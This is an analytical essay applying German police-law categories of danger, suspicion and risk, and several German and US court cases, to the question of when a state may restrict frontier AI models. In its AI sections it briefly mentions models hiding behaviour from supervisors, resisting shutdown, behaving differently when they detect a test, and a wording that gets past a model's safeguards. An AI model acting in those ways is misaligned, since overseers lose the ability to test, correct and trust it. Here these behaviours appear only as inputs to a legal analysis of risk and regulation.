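# When abstract danger justifies restricting AI capabilities before any harm occurs

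## What police law means by danger, suspicion and risk

German police law governs what the state may do to prevent harm that has not happened yet. It applies to more than police officers. "Police" once meant most of the administration, and the authorities that supervise building sites or dangerous dogs still use the same concepts as officers on patrol. Each federal state (Land) has its own police act for averting dangers, while the federal Code of Criminal Procedure governs prosecution. The police acts allow an authority to restrict a person who has injured nobody, and courts have been working out for some 140 years how much the authority must know first.

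Artificial intelligence now raises a comparable question. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and it might help an attacker break into a power grid or prepare a biological weapon. Some researchers also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' or society's interests in ways they cannot stop. A government has to act before the first disaster to prevent it, but if any frightening story were enough to justify action, it could forbid almost anything. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US suspended two models from the company Anthropic.

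German police law does not bind other countries, so an American regulator still needs an American statute. Outside Germany, the categories are useful as an analytical tool because they separate three things that public argument about AI often confuses: how probable a harm is, how much anyone knows about it, and how widely a measure applies.

### The Kreuzberg judgment

In the German states of the early modern period, "good policey" covered the whole welfare of the population. In *Kreuzbergerkenntnis*, Durner gives the example of bakers, whom the authorities chained up at the town pillory if their rolls were too small. Liberal writers later wanted to confine the police to real dangers. A clause in the Prussian General State Law of 1794 suggested a similar limit by giving the police the task of maintaining public peace, security and order, and of averting danger to the public or its individual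 members. But administrators continued to interpret "public order" as public welfare, which let them intervene in nearly every area of life.

In 1879 the Berlin police headquarters issued an ordinance to protect a national monument on the Kreuzberg, a hill near the city. New buildings in the neighbourhood could not be tall enough to block the view from the foot of the monument or the view of it, and the police could set the details case by case. The police relied on the ordinance to refuse a landowner permission for a four-storey residential building. He sued, and on 14 June 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court held the ordinance invalid.

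The judges found no statutory basis. The clause of 1794 referred to order and danger, and they read "order" as narrower than the common good. The drafting history supported this reading, since the legislators had deliberately dropped "public prosperity" from what the police were to protect. The court allowed that a grossly ugly building might still disturb public order, but held that a somewhat less open view did not. The state had to pass a special statute if it wanted to restrict owners for the sake of a view.

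Legal historians often call the judgment the breakthrough of the modern, rule-bound idea of policing, although Durner notes that the same court had decided almost the same facts in a similar way two years earlier. The judgment's division of responsibility between the authorities and parliament has lasted. Every German state still has a general clause, descended from the one of 1794, that lets the authorities act against dangers no more specific provision covers. Pursuing any aim other than averting danger requires a decision of parliament, and monument protection later became a separate field of law. The measure the court struck down was a general rule, so an authority could not escape the requirement of danger by regulating everybody at once.

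### What counts as a danger

Ibler's *Gefahrenverdacht und polizeiliche Generalklausel* gives the definition of danger that German lawyers now agree on. A danger under the general clause is a situation in the individual case that, if events run their course, will with sufficient probability harm a protected interest within a foreseeable time. The protected interests are public safety and public order. Public safety includes the rights of individuals, the legal order and the working of state institutions. Public order means the unwritten rules that people regard as indispensable for living together.

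For the probability of harm to be "sufficient", harm must be more than a bare possibility but need not be certain. Hypothesis and speculation are not enough, and neither is a mere nuisance. German courts set no percentage. They apply a sliding scale, so the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to act.

Under Ibler's definition, the harm need only be expected within a foreseeable time. *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse* (Rath 2026), a newspaper report, describes the traditional threshold more strictly, as harm that is immediately imminent. Some police powers do require immediacy. The police act of Baden-Württemberg, for example, allows one kind of detention only where officers cannot otherwise prevent a serious disturbance that is immediately imminent, or end one that has already begun. The difference matters for AI because months may pass between a model's completion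 and its first serious misuse.

Every finding of danger rests on a danger forecast, a reasoned prediction from the facts known at the time of the decision. The authority must first investigate with the means it has, then reason from what it knows and what it would have learned from a proper investigation, using expert knowledge and ordinary experience. Administrative courts review the forecast in full, but they judge it as of the time of the decision. If a careful official predicted harm and the prediction later turns out wrong, the measure remains lawful. German lawyers call this an apparent danger. The rule does not protect an official who was tired, frightened or overcautious and lacked adequate facts.

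Ibler also distinguishes latent danger, where harm becomes probable only if some new circumstance arises. Latent danger does not count as a danger under the general clause.

### One scale, one example

Consider a town with many old trees along its footpaths.

A **concrete danger** is a danger found in one particular case, and it permits an order in that case. Suppose an inspector finds that an oak beside the path to a school has a hollow trunk, rotten roots and a crown that leans over the path. The town can require the owner to fell the tree. As a rule, it may give such orders only to the person responsible for the danger, and to uninvolved people only in an emergency.

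The town's records also show that poplars beyond a certain age regularly drop heavy limbs onto paths in ordinary wind. Nobody has examined any particular poplar, but the records support a forecast about a type of situation. This is an **abstract danger**, and it permits a general rule. The town can pass an ordinance requiring everyone who owns such a poplar beside a path to cut back the crown, including an owner whose tree would have stood for another fifty years.

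Now the inspector finds a fungus at the foot of another oak. Some fungi destroy the heartwood and others are harmless, and she cannot tell from the outside which kind this is. She has a **suspicion of danger**, which means that facts point to a possible danger but she knows too little to forecast harm with sufficient probability. She may be missing facts about the tree's present state or about cause and effect, for instance if nobody knows how fast this fungus works. Unlike in a case of apparent danger, she knows that she lacks enough information. The normal response is to investigate, for instance by drilling into the trunk, and perhaps to close the path until the result arrives.

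Lawyers disagree about how far the authority may go at this point. It can look at the tree from the public path without any statutory power, because this infringes nobody's rights, but it needs one to drill into somebody's property. The prevailing view among German lawyers is that the general clause covers investigative measures such as test drilling and protective ones such as cordons. The Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg disagreed in October 2012, holding that without a concrete danger the authority needs a special statute. Ibler sides with the court. He argues that requiring sufficient probability would be pointless if a merely possible probability were enough. He also sees little risk that authorities would be unable to act, because under the sliding scale many apparent suspicions already count as dangers when the threatened harm is great. Legislators have also long been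 writing special powers for cases of suspicion. Under the Federal Soil Protection Act, for example, an authority with concrete indications of contamination can order those responsible for the land to carry out the necessary tests themselves.

Suppose next that foresters on another continent report a beetle that weakens oaks there. Nobody knows whether it would survive the local winter or attack the local species. This is a **risk**, a possibility of harm below the threshold of danger. The general clause gives the town no power to act on a risk, but parliament can pass a special statute that permits precaution. Precaution is state action before anyone can establish a danger, such as import checks or a duty to report dead trees. In Baden-Württemberg, the Mannheim court held in August 2021 that section 17 of the state's police act covers ordinances to avert danger and section 18 covers ordinances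 for precaution, according to a 2023 digest of police cases from the university HWR Berlin.

The last case is a healthy oak that passed inspection a month ago. A freak gust could still break off a limb. This is **residual risk**, the risk that remains once harm is practically excluded. Everyone must accept it, since a town could eliminate it only by cutting down all its trees. The term is used mainly in nuclear law, where the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1978 that citizens have to bear uncertainties beyond the limits of practical reason.

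| Category | What the authority can show | In the example | Power that normally goes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete danger | Sufficient probability of harm in one case | The hollow oak over the school path | An order in that case |
| Abstract danger | Sufficient probability of harm in a type of situation | Old poplars that regularly drop limbs | A general rule |
| Suspicion of danger | Facts that point to a danger, with too little knowledge for a forecast | The unidentified fungus | Investigation, sometimes provisional protection |
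| Risk | A possibility of harm below the threshold of danger | The foreign beetle | Precaution, under a special statute |
| Residual risk | Practical exclusion of harm | The sound oak in a freak gust | None |

The border between suspicion and risk is less clear than in the table. In the judgment that Ibler defends, the Mannheim court equated a suspicion with a mere "potential for concern", relying on a 1985 decision of the Federal Administrative Court about the planned nuclear power station at Wyhl. On that view, the authority needs a special statute to act on a suspicion too. The practical difference is that an inspector can test the object of a suspicion, whereas in the beetle example there may be nothing in town to test.

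### Why an abstract danger is not a weaker one

In German police law, an abstract danger must meet the same standard of probability as a concrete danger, although "abstract" suggests something remote or theoretical in ordinary speech. The two differ in how general the forecast is. The town must show something about the hollow oak itself, while for the poplars it must show how poplars of that age and position behave. If the records showed only that a limb might conceivably fall one day, neither the ordinance nor an order against a single owner would be valid. The Federal Administrative Court applied this standard in 2002, when it rejected parts of a state ordinance on dangerous dogs.

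The claim that any AI model above a certain size could escape human control and cause a catastrophe describes an abstract danger only if facts support the forecast that models of this class will, with sufficient probability, cause that harm. Without such facts, it describes a risk, even though it concerns a whole class of models and seems to call for a general rule. Stating a fear in general terms does not make the harm more probable. A speculative catastrophe is therefore usually a question of risk and precaution. There can be exceptions because, under the sliding scale, a low probability may be sufficient when the harm would be catastrophic, and evidence about such models can accumulate until it supports a forecast.

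Classifying a threat from AI as a risk rather than a danger does not rule out restricting the developer, but it leaves that decision to the legislature. After the Kreuzberg judgment, the Prussian police could not protect a view, but the legislature could. A parliament that wants precautions against AI catastrophe can likewise pass a statute for them. An authority that has only the power to avert danger cannot make that decision itself by calling the risk an abstract danger.

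### Bavaria's "impending danger"

In July 2017 Bavaria added a category below concrete danger, called impending danger (*drohende Gefahr*), which is now in Article 11a of the state's police act. The police may take the measures needed to clarify the facts and prevent a danger from arising if one of two conditions is met in the individual case. The first is that a person's individual conduct establishes a concrete probability of attacks of considerable intensity or effect within a foreseeable time. The second is that preparatory acts allow the conclusion that events of a recognisable kind are leading to such attacks. The clause protects only weighty interests, including life, health, the security of the state and critical infrastructure.

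The wording comes largely from the Federal Constitutional Court's April 2016 judgment on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. The court said that legislators need not keep to the traditional model of concrete dangers and may require less knowledge of how harm would come about, at least for surveillance against terrorism. Austermann and Schlichte, in *Gefährliche Begriffe?!*, point out that the judgment dealt only with measures to investigate a danger, while Bavaria created a general power that also allows officers to intervene in events. They also object that the police now predict that a person will become an offender, rather than that a particular harmful event will occur.

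Lawyers disagree about how much, if at all, the clause lowers the threshold. Austermann and Schlichte found commentators who equated impending danger with concrete danger, others who thought the new term might raise the threshold, and one who read it as accepting a lower probability. Nobody disputes that the police need to know less about how the harm would come about. Hanschmann argues in *„Gefährder“* that the evidence is the problem, because long before an attack the same act can be innocent or a preparation for murder. Once possibility replaces sufficient probability, he argues, the authority knows much less when it acts. He adds that officials in environmental, health or technology law can at least use statistics and scientific expertise, which hardly exist for the future conduct of a suspected terrorist.

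So far the category has survived in court, in a narrower form. In VerfGH München's *Entscheidung v. 14.06.2023* (2023) the Bavarian Constitutional Court upheld the state's rules on preventive detention. On 13 March 2025 it turned to Article 11a itself. As the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof explained in *Generalklausel des Art. 11 a Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2025), the article is compatible with the state constitution only if the police read it restrictively:

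- Where the police rely on a person's conduct, "attacks" means terrorist or comparable attacks on the listed interests.
- The gravest intrusions into fundamental rights are possible, if at all, only for a transitional period, when a new kind of threat has appeared that the legislature has not yet considered.
- Measures must not cut deeply into a person's control over their own data.

The article also does not authorize secret measures or action against uninvolved third parties. In a statement from the Bayerische Staatsregierung, Bavaria's interior minister took the ruling as confirmation that the category is now established. That reading is generous, because the court upheld the text only under conditions.

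The Federal Constitutional Court heard challenges to the Bavarian act on 7 July 2026. The detectives' union BDK, which supports the law and spoke at the hearing, expected no decision for some weeks (*Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Polizeiaufgabengesetz Bayern*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, so it is still undecided whether the federal constitution permits the category.

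The clause is useful for AI only as a comparison. It concerns attacks and the people who prepare them, and would need substantial rewriting to cover an accident or a loss of control. The Bavarian court's allowance for new threats is more interesting, because the court treats broad emergency powers as a temporary measure until the legislature has dealt with the subject.

### The stages at which a state can restrict a model

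A capability evaluation tests what a frontier model can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into a protected computer network. Safeguards are measures to stop people from using the model's dangerous capabilities. The model may refuse certain requests, filters may block its answers, and the developer may monitor users or limit access. An evaluation without safeguards measures what the model could do in the worst case, but does not predict what will happen once the safeguards are on. If harm becomes probable only when somebody defeats the safeguards, the case can resemble what police law calls latent danger, unless facts suggest that somebody will soon defeat them.

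During training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model on large clusters of chips. A state could require notice or permission, cap the computing power or order a pause. What is called a danger is most often only a risk at this stage, because the finished model does not exist yet and any forecast must rely on earlier models and on tests of unfinished versions.

During internal use, the company's own staff work with the model before the public can. Thieves may still copy the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may act in ways that nobody intended. An authority could limit the tasks the model performs or demand stronger security. Evaluators can now investigate a suspicion by testing the actual system.

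At release, the developer can offer the model as a service on its own computers or publish the weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Possible restrictions include delay, mandatory safeguards and limiting access to selected customers. The forecast must now also account for who will use the model.

After release, experience from real use replaces part of the guesswork. The developer of a hosted service can still tighten the safeguards or switch off access, and an authority can order it to do so. If the weights have been published, an order to the developer does not retrieve the copies that people hold elsewhere.

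## Deciding whether there is a danger or only a suspicion

On 26 June 2000 two dogs killed a child who was playing in a schoolyard in Hamburg. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), in a 2004 ruling on a federal dog statute, described them as crossbreeds of bull terrier, pit bull and American Staffordshire terrier. Within ten days of the attack, Rhineland-Palatinate and Lower Saxony had issued ordinances that singled out certain breeds. In both states the executive made the ordinance under its general power to avert danger, so the breed lists were lawful only if the listed breeds posed an abstract danger. Two high courts considered the same scientific dispute and reached opposite results.

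### Lower Saxony's breed list

Lower Saxony chose the harsher rules. Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Rechtmäßigkeit der Kampfundeverordnung* (2002), a legal opinion by that state parliament's research service, says they banned private individuals from keeping or breeding bull terriers, American Staffordshire terriers, pit bulls or their crosses. Existing owners could apply for an exemption if the dog passed a temperament test and they had a clean record and enough knowledge of dogs. They then had to sterilise the dog and keep it muzzled and on a lead outside the home or an escape-proof property. A dog that failed the test because of exceptional aggression that seriously endangered people had to be killed. Eleven other breeds, including Rottweilers and Dobermanns, needed only a lead and muzzle.

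There was plenty of evidence on breed and aggression, but it was hard to interpret. Singer (2005) collects much of it in *Kritische Auseinandersetzung mit der höchstrichterlichen Rechtsprechung zu den wesentlichen Problembereichen der Gesetzgebung*, a veterinary dissertation that opposes breed lists. In a 1991 survey, 282 cities reported which breeds had given the authorities cause to act. German shepherds came first, mixed breeds second and Rottweilers third, while pit bulls came tenth and American Staffordshire terriers tied for 47th. A common breed will rank high in such a list even if its dogs are placid, and nobody knew how many dogs of each breed there were. Estimates for German shepherds ranged from 220,000 to 600,000, so a bite rate based on the higher figure would be little more than a third of one based on the lower.

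Owners further complicated the evidence. People who want an intimidating dog choose breeds with a fierce reputation and often keep them alone in kennels or on business premises, which makes dogs more aggressive. In a later survey of 230 cities, 76 per cent blamed incidents mainly on the owner and 15.5 per cent on the animal. But the veterinary scientist Unshelm, whom the courts often cited, thought heightened aggression was disproportionately common among bull-type terriers, partly because of breeding. He also warned that a breed's record depends strongly on how many irresponsible people buy it.

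The temperament tests under the ordinance produced better data. Singer reports that the researcher Mittmann evaluated 415 dogs of six listed breeds or types. Of these, 395 behaved appropriately, 19 reacted in an undesirable but understandable way, and one showed disturbed, excessive aggression. Mittmann had no control group of other breeds, so the tests could not show whether the listed dogs were more aggressive than average, but the results make it hard to argue that excessive aggression was typical of the listed dogs.

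Dog owners challenged the ordinance, and in May 2001 the state's Higher Administrative Court struck down important parts of it. The court accepted that the listed breeds posed an abstract danger. It objected mainly that owners could not get an exemption by proving an individual dog harmless, and that the list left out German shepherds.

On 3 July 2002 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the result in four parallel judgments (6 CN 5.01 to 8.01), but on the more basic ground that the state's police act did not authorise the breed rules at all. The ordinance treated dogs as dangerous purely because of their breed. Experts suspected that some breeds had inherited excessive aggression, but they disagreed about how much this mattered compared with training, the owner's competence and the dog's situation. The judges found no meaningful statistics, other reliable experience or genetic studies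 that would settle the point.

The court then distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Every forecast is uncertain about how events will turn out, and an authority may act despite that. Here the authority was also uncertain about the facts on which it had to base its forecast, because nobody could say whether breed caused attacks, so it had only a suspicion of danger. The gravity of a possible attack did not turn that suspicion into a danger, because the sliding scale does not make up for missing facts. The court left it to parliament to decide whether to restrict people's freedom on a suspicion, because that is a political judgment about which risks the public will tolerate and how much freedom it will give up for safety.

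The court said that the suspicion could at most justify making owners have their dogs tested, provided the state imposed no further restrictions once a dog had passed. Lower Saxony failed this condition because it required a lead and muzzle even after a pass. The ordinance in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern came closer to meeting it, and the judges sent that part of a parallel case back to the lower court. They also thought there was much to be said for the validity of an ordinance aimed instead at the dangers that dogs in general undoubtedly pose. A state could have based such a rule on size or biting power, but that possibility did not justify a breed list.

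### Rhineland-Palatinate's breed list

A year earlier, in July 2001, the Constitutional Court of Rhineland-Palatinate had upheld a shorter list. That state's ordinance defined some dogs as dangerous by their conduct, such as biting or jumping at people in a threatening way. It also classed all pit bull terriers, American Staffordshire terriers and Staffordshire bull terriers as dangerous, and gave owners no chance to prove that a particular dog was harmless. It banned breeding and trade, and required permits, microchips, leads and muzzles, although people who already owned such a dog only had to notify the authority.

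The judges acknowledged the scientific dispute about breed. They thought the ministry had reviewed the literature reliably and had noticed the dispute, so it could defensibly side with the experts who considered the three breeds more dangerous. The court would have intervened only if the ministry had gathered its facts unreliably, or if its view had been obviously wrong and clearly refutable. It also accepted the ministry's judgment that letting owners rebut the presumption would protect the public less well. When owners complained that shepherds bit more often, the court replied that the relevant figure was how often a breed attracted attention relative to its numbers. It said the three breeds stood out on that measure, although the research service of the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz later noted that meaningful data of this kind were very scarce.

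Both courts required an abstract danger, but they disagreed about who decides whether the known facts establish one. The Rhineland-Palatinate court held that the scientific dispute left the ministry free to choose between defensible opinions. The federal court treated the same dispute as proof that the ministry didn't know enough to make a forecast. It allowed the executive some latitude in deciding how probable a grave harm must be, but none in deciding whether the factual basis was good enough.

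The courts also disagreed about the source of the danger. The Rhineland-Palatinate court found an abstract danger in keeping any dog, especially a large and strong one, because any dog may attack without warning. The breed list then only determined which owners would bear the burden. In the federal court's view, an authority that singles out breeds in an ordinance must show that the danger comes from the breed. The difference would matter for AI if an official argued that software in general can cause harm and then restricted three named models. Under the federal approach, the official would need evidence about what sets those three apart.

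Most higher courts before 2002 gave the executive the wider latitude, and they had a serious reason, which Berlin's constitutional court put as the need to protect life even when reliable studies are missing. Under the federal judgment, parliament can still order precautions in such cases, but it may be slow. The research service also complained that the federal judges never named the scientific sources behind their view of dog behaviour. It concluded that the breed list in its own state would probably be void on the federal reasoning, although the judgment did not formally affect that list. *Praktische Auswirkungen des Gesetzes zur Bekämpfung gefährlicher Hunde* (Kopp, Goldmann and colleagues, 2003), a parliamentary question, lists further federal rulings of December 2002, which brought the number of states whose ordinances the court had dealt with to three.

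The federal approach is more useful for deciding what kind of case an authority has, because the authority must state separately how likely the harm is and how it knows this.

### Freiburg's drinking ban

The Mannheim court applied the federal approach to people in July 2009. Freiburg had banned drinking in the streets of a nightlife quarter called the Bermuda Triangle. The Local's *Freiburg public drinking ban overturned* (2009) reported that the ban ran from Friday through Monday every week. It also covered carrying alcohol with the visible intention of drinking it there, but licensed terraces were exempt. The city wanted to prevent assaults and relied on a police study. The police had counted 82 violent offences in the area and hours concerned between January and May 2007, and 69 in the same months of 2008, under an earlier version of the ban, a fall of 16 per cent.

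Kaufmann's case note *Unwirksamkeit einer Polizeiverordnung zur Begrenzung des Alkoholkonsums im öffentlichen Straßenraum*, which agrees with the judgment, explains why the court was not persuaded. The city had to show that the behaviour it banned, drinking one's own alcohol in those streets, regularly and typically led to violence. But most people do not become violent when they drink, and the effect depends on the person and the circumstances. The police could not say how many offences resulted from the banned behaviour, before or after the ban. They could not separate offences in the street from offences inside buildings, so they assumed an even split as a rule of thumb. A simple calculation supports the court's doubts. If offences occur independently of each other, the difference between two counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 12 (the square root of 82 + 69), so a fall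 of 13 could easily be due to chance.

The city also asked for two years to observe the ban's effects. The court refused because this would have let the city restrict everyone before finding out whether there was a danger. It pointed out that the police could still act against individual drunk people who posed a danger, for instance by ordering them to leave. Kaufmann adds that drinking was only the first step in a long causal chain. Drinking may contribute to an assault, but assault is not a typical consequence of it.

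The judgment had a drawback, because police in towns with such bans had seen a considerable drop in alcohol-related disturbances, according to Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Teilbericht Recht*. A measure can reduce harm even though the behaviour it forbids is usually harmless, but reducing harm does not by itself bring the measure under the general power to avert danger. Other courts have required less. A city paper on München Transparent, a website with Munich council documents, cites a Bavarian decision under which drinking need only be a possible contributory trigger of offences. But Bavaria has a special statute on local drinking bans, so the two positions need not conflict.

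### The questions that decide the classification

The authority must first name the type of situation it considers dangerous, and it should define that type by the feature that leads to the harm. Lower Saxony classified dogs by breed, although the evidence for size and biting power was better. In 1998 the Mannheim court rejected an ordinance in Ravensburg because it also covered "quiet drinkers" who bothered nobody. A rule for AI models could refer to the computing power used in training, the company that made them, or a demonstrated ability such as breaking into a well-defended network. The ability is closest to the harm. A rule based on computing power would need evidence that computing power correlates with the ability, just as a rule based on breed needed evidence that breed correlated with attacks.

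The authority must also say which harm it expects. Freiburg at least named bodily injury, so the court could ask how often street drinking led to it. "Catastrophe" is too vague to test in this way, but evidence can support or undermine a forecast that someone will use a model to shut down hospital computers.

*Gefahrenabwehr und Gefahrenvorsorge* (Hartmann 2012) divides every finding of danger into a diagnosis of the present situation and a forecast built on it. The diagnosis must rest on established facts. The forecast can rest on sound experience or statistics about what usually follows, and the authority need not understand the mechanism. This matters for AI because nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers, but evaluators can record what it does in a thousand attempts. The city of Konstanz lacked such evidence when it banned glass containers on its lakeshore. It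 had no reliable figures on litter or injuries, and the Mannheim court struck down the ban in July 2012.

When knowledge is missing, whether there is a suspicion or a risk depends on whether anyone could obtain that knowledge. Hartmann reserves "suspicion" for gaps that investigation can in principle close. Konstanz, for example, could have counted the cuts from broken glass. Hartmann speaks of risk where a technology is so new that only theoretical models exist, or where a system is too complex to diagnose reliably. Hartmann also criticises the Mannheim court for going well beyond the 2002 dog judgment in its treatment of danger and precaution.

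Finally, the raised probability of harm must apply to most members of the class. Few of them need to actually cause harm, since Hartmann notes that a probability can be sufficient without exceeding one half. For example, every old poplar of a certain kind may be somewhat likely to drop a limb, although few do so in any year. With the listed dogs, a small number of animals may have accounted for most of the danger, in which case testing each dog identifies the dangerous ones better than a rule covering all of them.

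### Five situations involving AI

An authority that suspends a model, as the US did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, might be responding to very different kinds of evidence. The following five cases are hypothetical.

If a hospital's security staff see an intruder moving through its network, and the developer's records show that the intruder is directing an AI model, the danger is concrete and some of the harm has already occurred. An authority can order the developer to cut off the intruder's account, but it is less clear whether it could switch off the whole model. For that, it would need facts showing that the attack will continue or that others are about to copy it, because the finding concerns only one use of the model and the other customers have done nothing wrong.

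A class of models shown to carry out severe attacks without human help is the best candidate for an abstract danger, because the class is defined by the ability that does the damage. Evaluators might show this by testing several models and finding that each repeatedly breaks into realistic, well-defended networks without guidance. The tests alone don't establish that harm is likely, because attackers must also be able to get the models and have a reason to use them. If anyone can download the models, ordinary experience with criminals is enough to predict that some will use them for attacks. If the developer offers them only to a few vetted customers behind strong safeguards, the case looks more like latent danger.

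A developer could cite Freiburg to argue that its model, like a bottle of beer, is only the start of a long causal chain. The comparison is weak when the model carries out most of the steps in that chain itself, but stronger when the model only explains hacking techniques and a person still has to do the difficult work.

**A report of one way around a model's safeguards.** A researcher tells the authority that a certain wording makes a model answer requests it should refuse. Taken alone, this is a suspicion. The authority does not know whether the method works reliably, whether it unlocks anything seriously harmful or whether the developer can block it, but evaluators can test all of this quickly. The 2002 judgment suggests testing the model and dropping the matter if it passes. Whether the authority can also limit access in the meantime depends on its legal powers and on how grave the possible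 harm is. If earlier tests have shown that the model can carry out severe attacks, and the method is simple, reliable and already public, the authority knows enough to make a forecast and has found a danger. If the method only yields information available in any library, there is neither a danger nor a suspicion.

Some researchers argue that an AI system far more capable than people could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that people could not stop it. No such system is available to test, and nobody has experience with one. On Hartmann's distinction, this is a risk. The argument may be right and still not provide the facts that a danger forecast needs.

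Parts of the argument can be tested, however. Evaluators can check whether existing models hide their behaviour from supervisors or resist being shut down. If a particular model repeatedly does either, the authority has facts about that model that may amount to a suspicion. It would still need separate evidence that this behaviour could lead to loss of control, because a model that deceives an evaluator in a laboratory may be unable to escape the laboratory.

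**An unspecified unknown harm.** Someone argues that a new model should stay off the market because it might do something nobody has thought of. The authority can name neither the type of situation nor the harm, so it cannot begin a forecast. There is not even a suspicion of danger, because no facts point to one. Nor is this residual risk, which presupposes that harm is practically excluded, because nobody can show that for a harm nobody has described. One could therefore treat it as a very weak form of risk. Parliament might reasonably require developers of new models to report surprising incidents, because that would help to identify unknown harms. A ban is much harder to justify, because no finding could ever show that it was no longer necessary.

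### Are AI models too few and too new?

Germany has many thousands of dogs of the common breeds, and people have long lived with dogs, whereas there are few frontier models and developers replace them often. A critic could therefore argue that people can never build up experience with a class of AI models, and that the concept of abstract danger is useless for them.

The dog cases partly undermine this objection. Lower Saxony had plenty of dogs and years of bite records but still could not separate the effect of breed from the effect of owners. A smaller class can be easier to assess if investigators can isolate the cause. They often can with an AI model, because they can run it thousands of times, change one condition and compare the results. Copies with the same weights are also far more alike than two pit bulls are, so tests of one copy are good evidence about the others if the settings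 and safeguards are the same.

The German definition does not require long experience either, since expert knowledge can also support a forecast. Much of the experience relevant to forecasting cyberattacks is about people, such as how criminals choose targets and how quickly they adopt new tools, so forecasters do not have to start from scratch with each new model.

The objection is more convincing when a rule must cover future models. Tests of today's systems do not show how a successor with new abilities and different safeguards will behave, and a class defined too broadly will soon include models that nobody has examined. Defining the class narrowly by demonstrated ability avoids this, but the authority must then test each new model to find out whether the rule applies. Loss of control is even harder to assess, because there is no record of comparable cases and a model that detects a test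 may behave differently outside it. Even thousands of identical runs may therefore reveal little about how the model would behave in the situation the authority fears.

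## Weighing the probability of harm against its severity

An authority that has enough facts for a forecast must still decide whether the harm is probable enough to act on. Under the sliding scale, which German lawyers call the *je-desto* formula (roughly "the more, the less"), the more severe the harm would be, the less probable it has to be. A town may have to tolerate a weak branch over a compost heap until it is very likely to fall, but it can order the owner to remove the same branch much earlier if it hangs over a school path.

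In its 1978 nuclear decision, the Federal Constitutional Court held that a nuclear accident would be so grave that even a remote probability of one can oblige the legislature to protect citizens. In April 2006 the court limited how far severity can make up for low probability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia had searched the records of universities and registration offices for possible terrorist "sleepers". The court held that even when the threatened harm is of the greatest weight, the police need a sufficient probability of it, supported by specific facts. The general threat of terrorism since 2001 was not enough. The required probability also rises with how deeply the measure intrudes on people's rights.

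### From Dennis to Brandenburg

American judges arrived at a similar rule in a case about speech. In July 1948 prosecutors charged the leaders of the Communist Party with conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Earlier decisions had allowed punishment for speech only if it created a "clear and present danger", and the party had not attempted a revolution. MTSU's *Dennis v. United States*, an encyclopedia article from a Tennessee university, recounts how the appeals judge Learned Hand asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy must wait. He answered that courts should discount the gravity of the evil by its improbability and ask whether the result justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger.

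In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), four U.S. Supreme Court justices adopted Hand's wording, and the Court upheld the convictions. The four wrote that a government need not wait to act until rebels have laid their plans and are awaiting the signal. This is the strongest argument for acting early, and it applies to many harms besides revolution.

But the justices applied the formula loosely. They said that even an attempt doomed to fail would be a sufficient evil, so the probability of success was not the test. A failed uprising is much more likely than a successful one, and also much less harmful. Each harm needs to be weighed by its own probability, so combining the gravity of the government's fall with the probability of a mere attempt overstates the danger. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, for instance by combining the probability that somebody will misuse a model with the death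 toll of the worst misuse imaginable.

The justices also relied on "the inflammable nature of world conditions" and on uprisings in other countries, although the years covered by the indictment had passed without an attempt to overthrow the government. In 2006, the German judges refused to accept this kind of general background in place of facts about the case.

In 1969 the Supreme Court replaced the test for speech in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for a speech at a rally. The court reversed the conviction and held that a state may punish the advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The court did not formally overrule *Dennis*, but the new test does not weigh severity against probability as Hand's did. A small chance that a speech will eventually contribute to a revolution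 does not justify punishing the speaker, however terrible the revolution would be. *Brandenburg* concerns speech that advocates lawbreaking, and judges continued to use the sliding scale for pollution and poisons.

### Asbestos, lead and benzene

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres, which reached the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Asbestos workers had somewhat more gastrointestinal cancer than other people, perhaps because they swallowed fibres they had inhaled and then coughed up. Nobody had shown that drinking the fibres caused cancer. In April 1974 a trial judge nevertheless ordered the company to stop its discharges at once, which closed the plant.

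In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, assessed the probability of harm separately from its consequences, and used both to decide whether to issue an order and how strict to make it. The court could not say that harm was more likely than not, or forecast any rise in cancer rates. Because the possible harm was cancer, a "reasonable medical concern" was still enough to make the company end the pollution, but not enough for an immediate shutdown. The plant accounted for 12 per cent of the nation's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*, and the judges thought that a danger neither imminent nor certain did not justify the economic damage of closing it. They gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste to a site on land, but required it to start sooner on its air emissions because the evidence that inhaled asbestos causes disease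 was stronger.

The next year, another appeals court described more exactly how probability and severity trade off. Congress had allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority held that a less likely harm can endanger the public just as much as a more likely one if it is more severe. It described the necessary risk as inversely proportional to the harm, so if a harm is ten times worse, a tenth of the probability is enough. It also noted that the agency had ordered a reduction over five years, to an average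 of half a gram per gallon, rather than a ban.

The majority compared this power with another section of the same statute, which required proof of an actual adverse effect before the agency could list a pollutant. It found this stricter threshold reasonable because a listing forced every state to meet national standards on a fixed timetable, with little regard for cost. A more disruptive measure can therefore require firmer proof, as in German law.

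Three of the dissenters argued that the regulation failed even on the majority's reading of the statute. The agency had claimed that many adults in cities had too much lead in their blood, but a study of 1,935 people in seven cities had found elevated levels in three at most. The agency never explained why it relied on other studies instead. Lowering the required probability of harm would not resolve this objection, which concerns how the agency estimated that probability.

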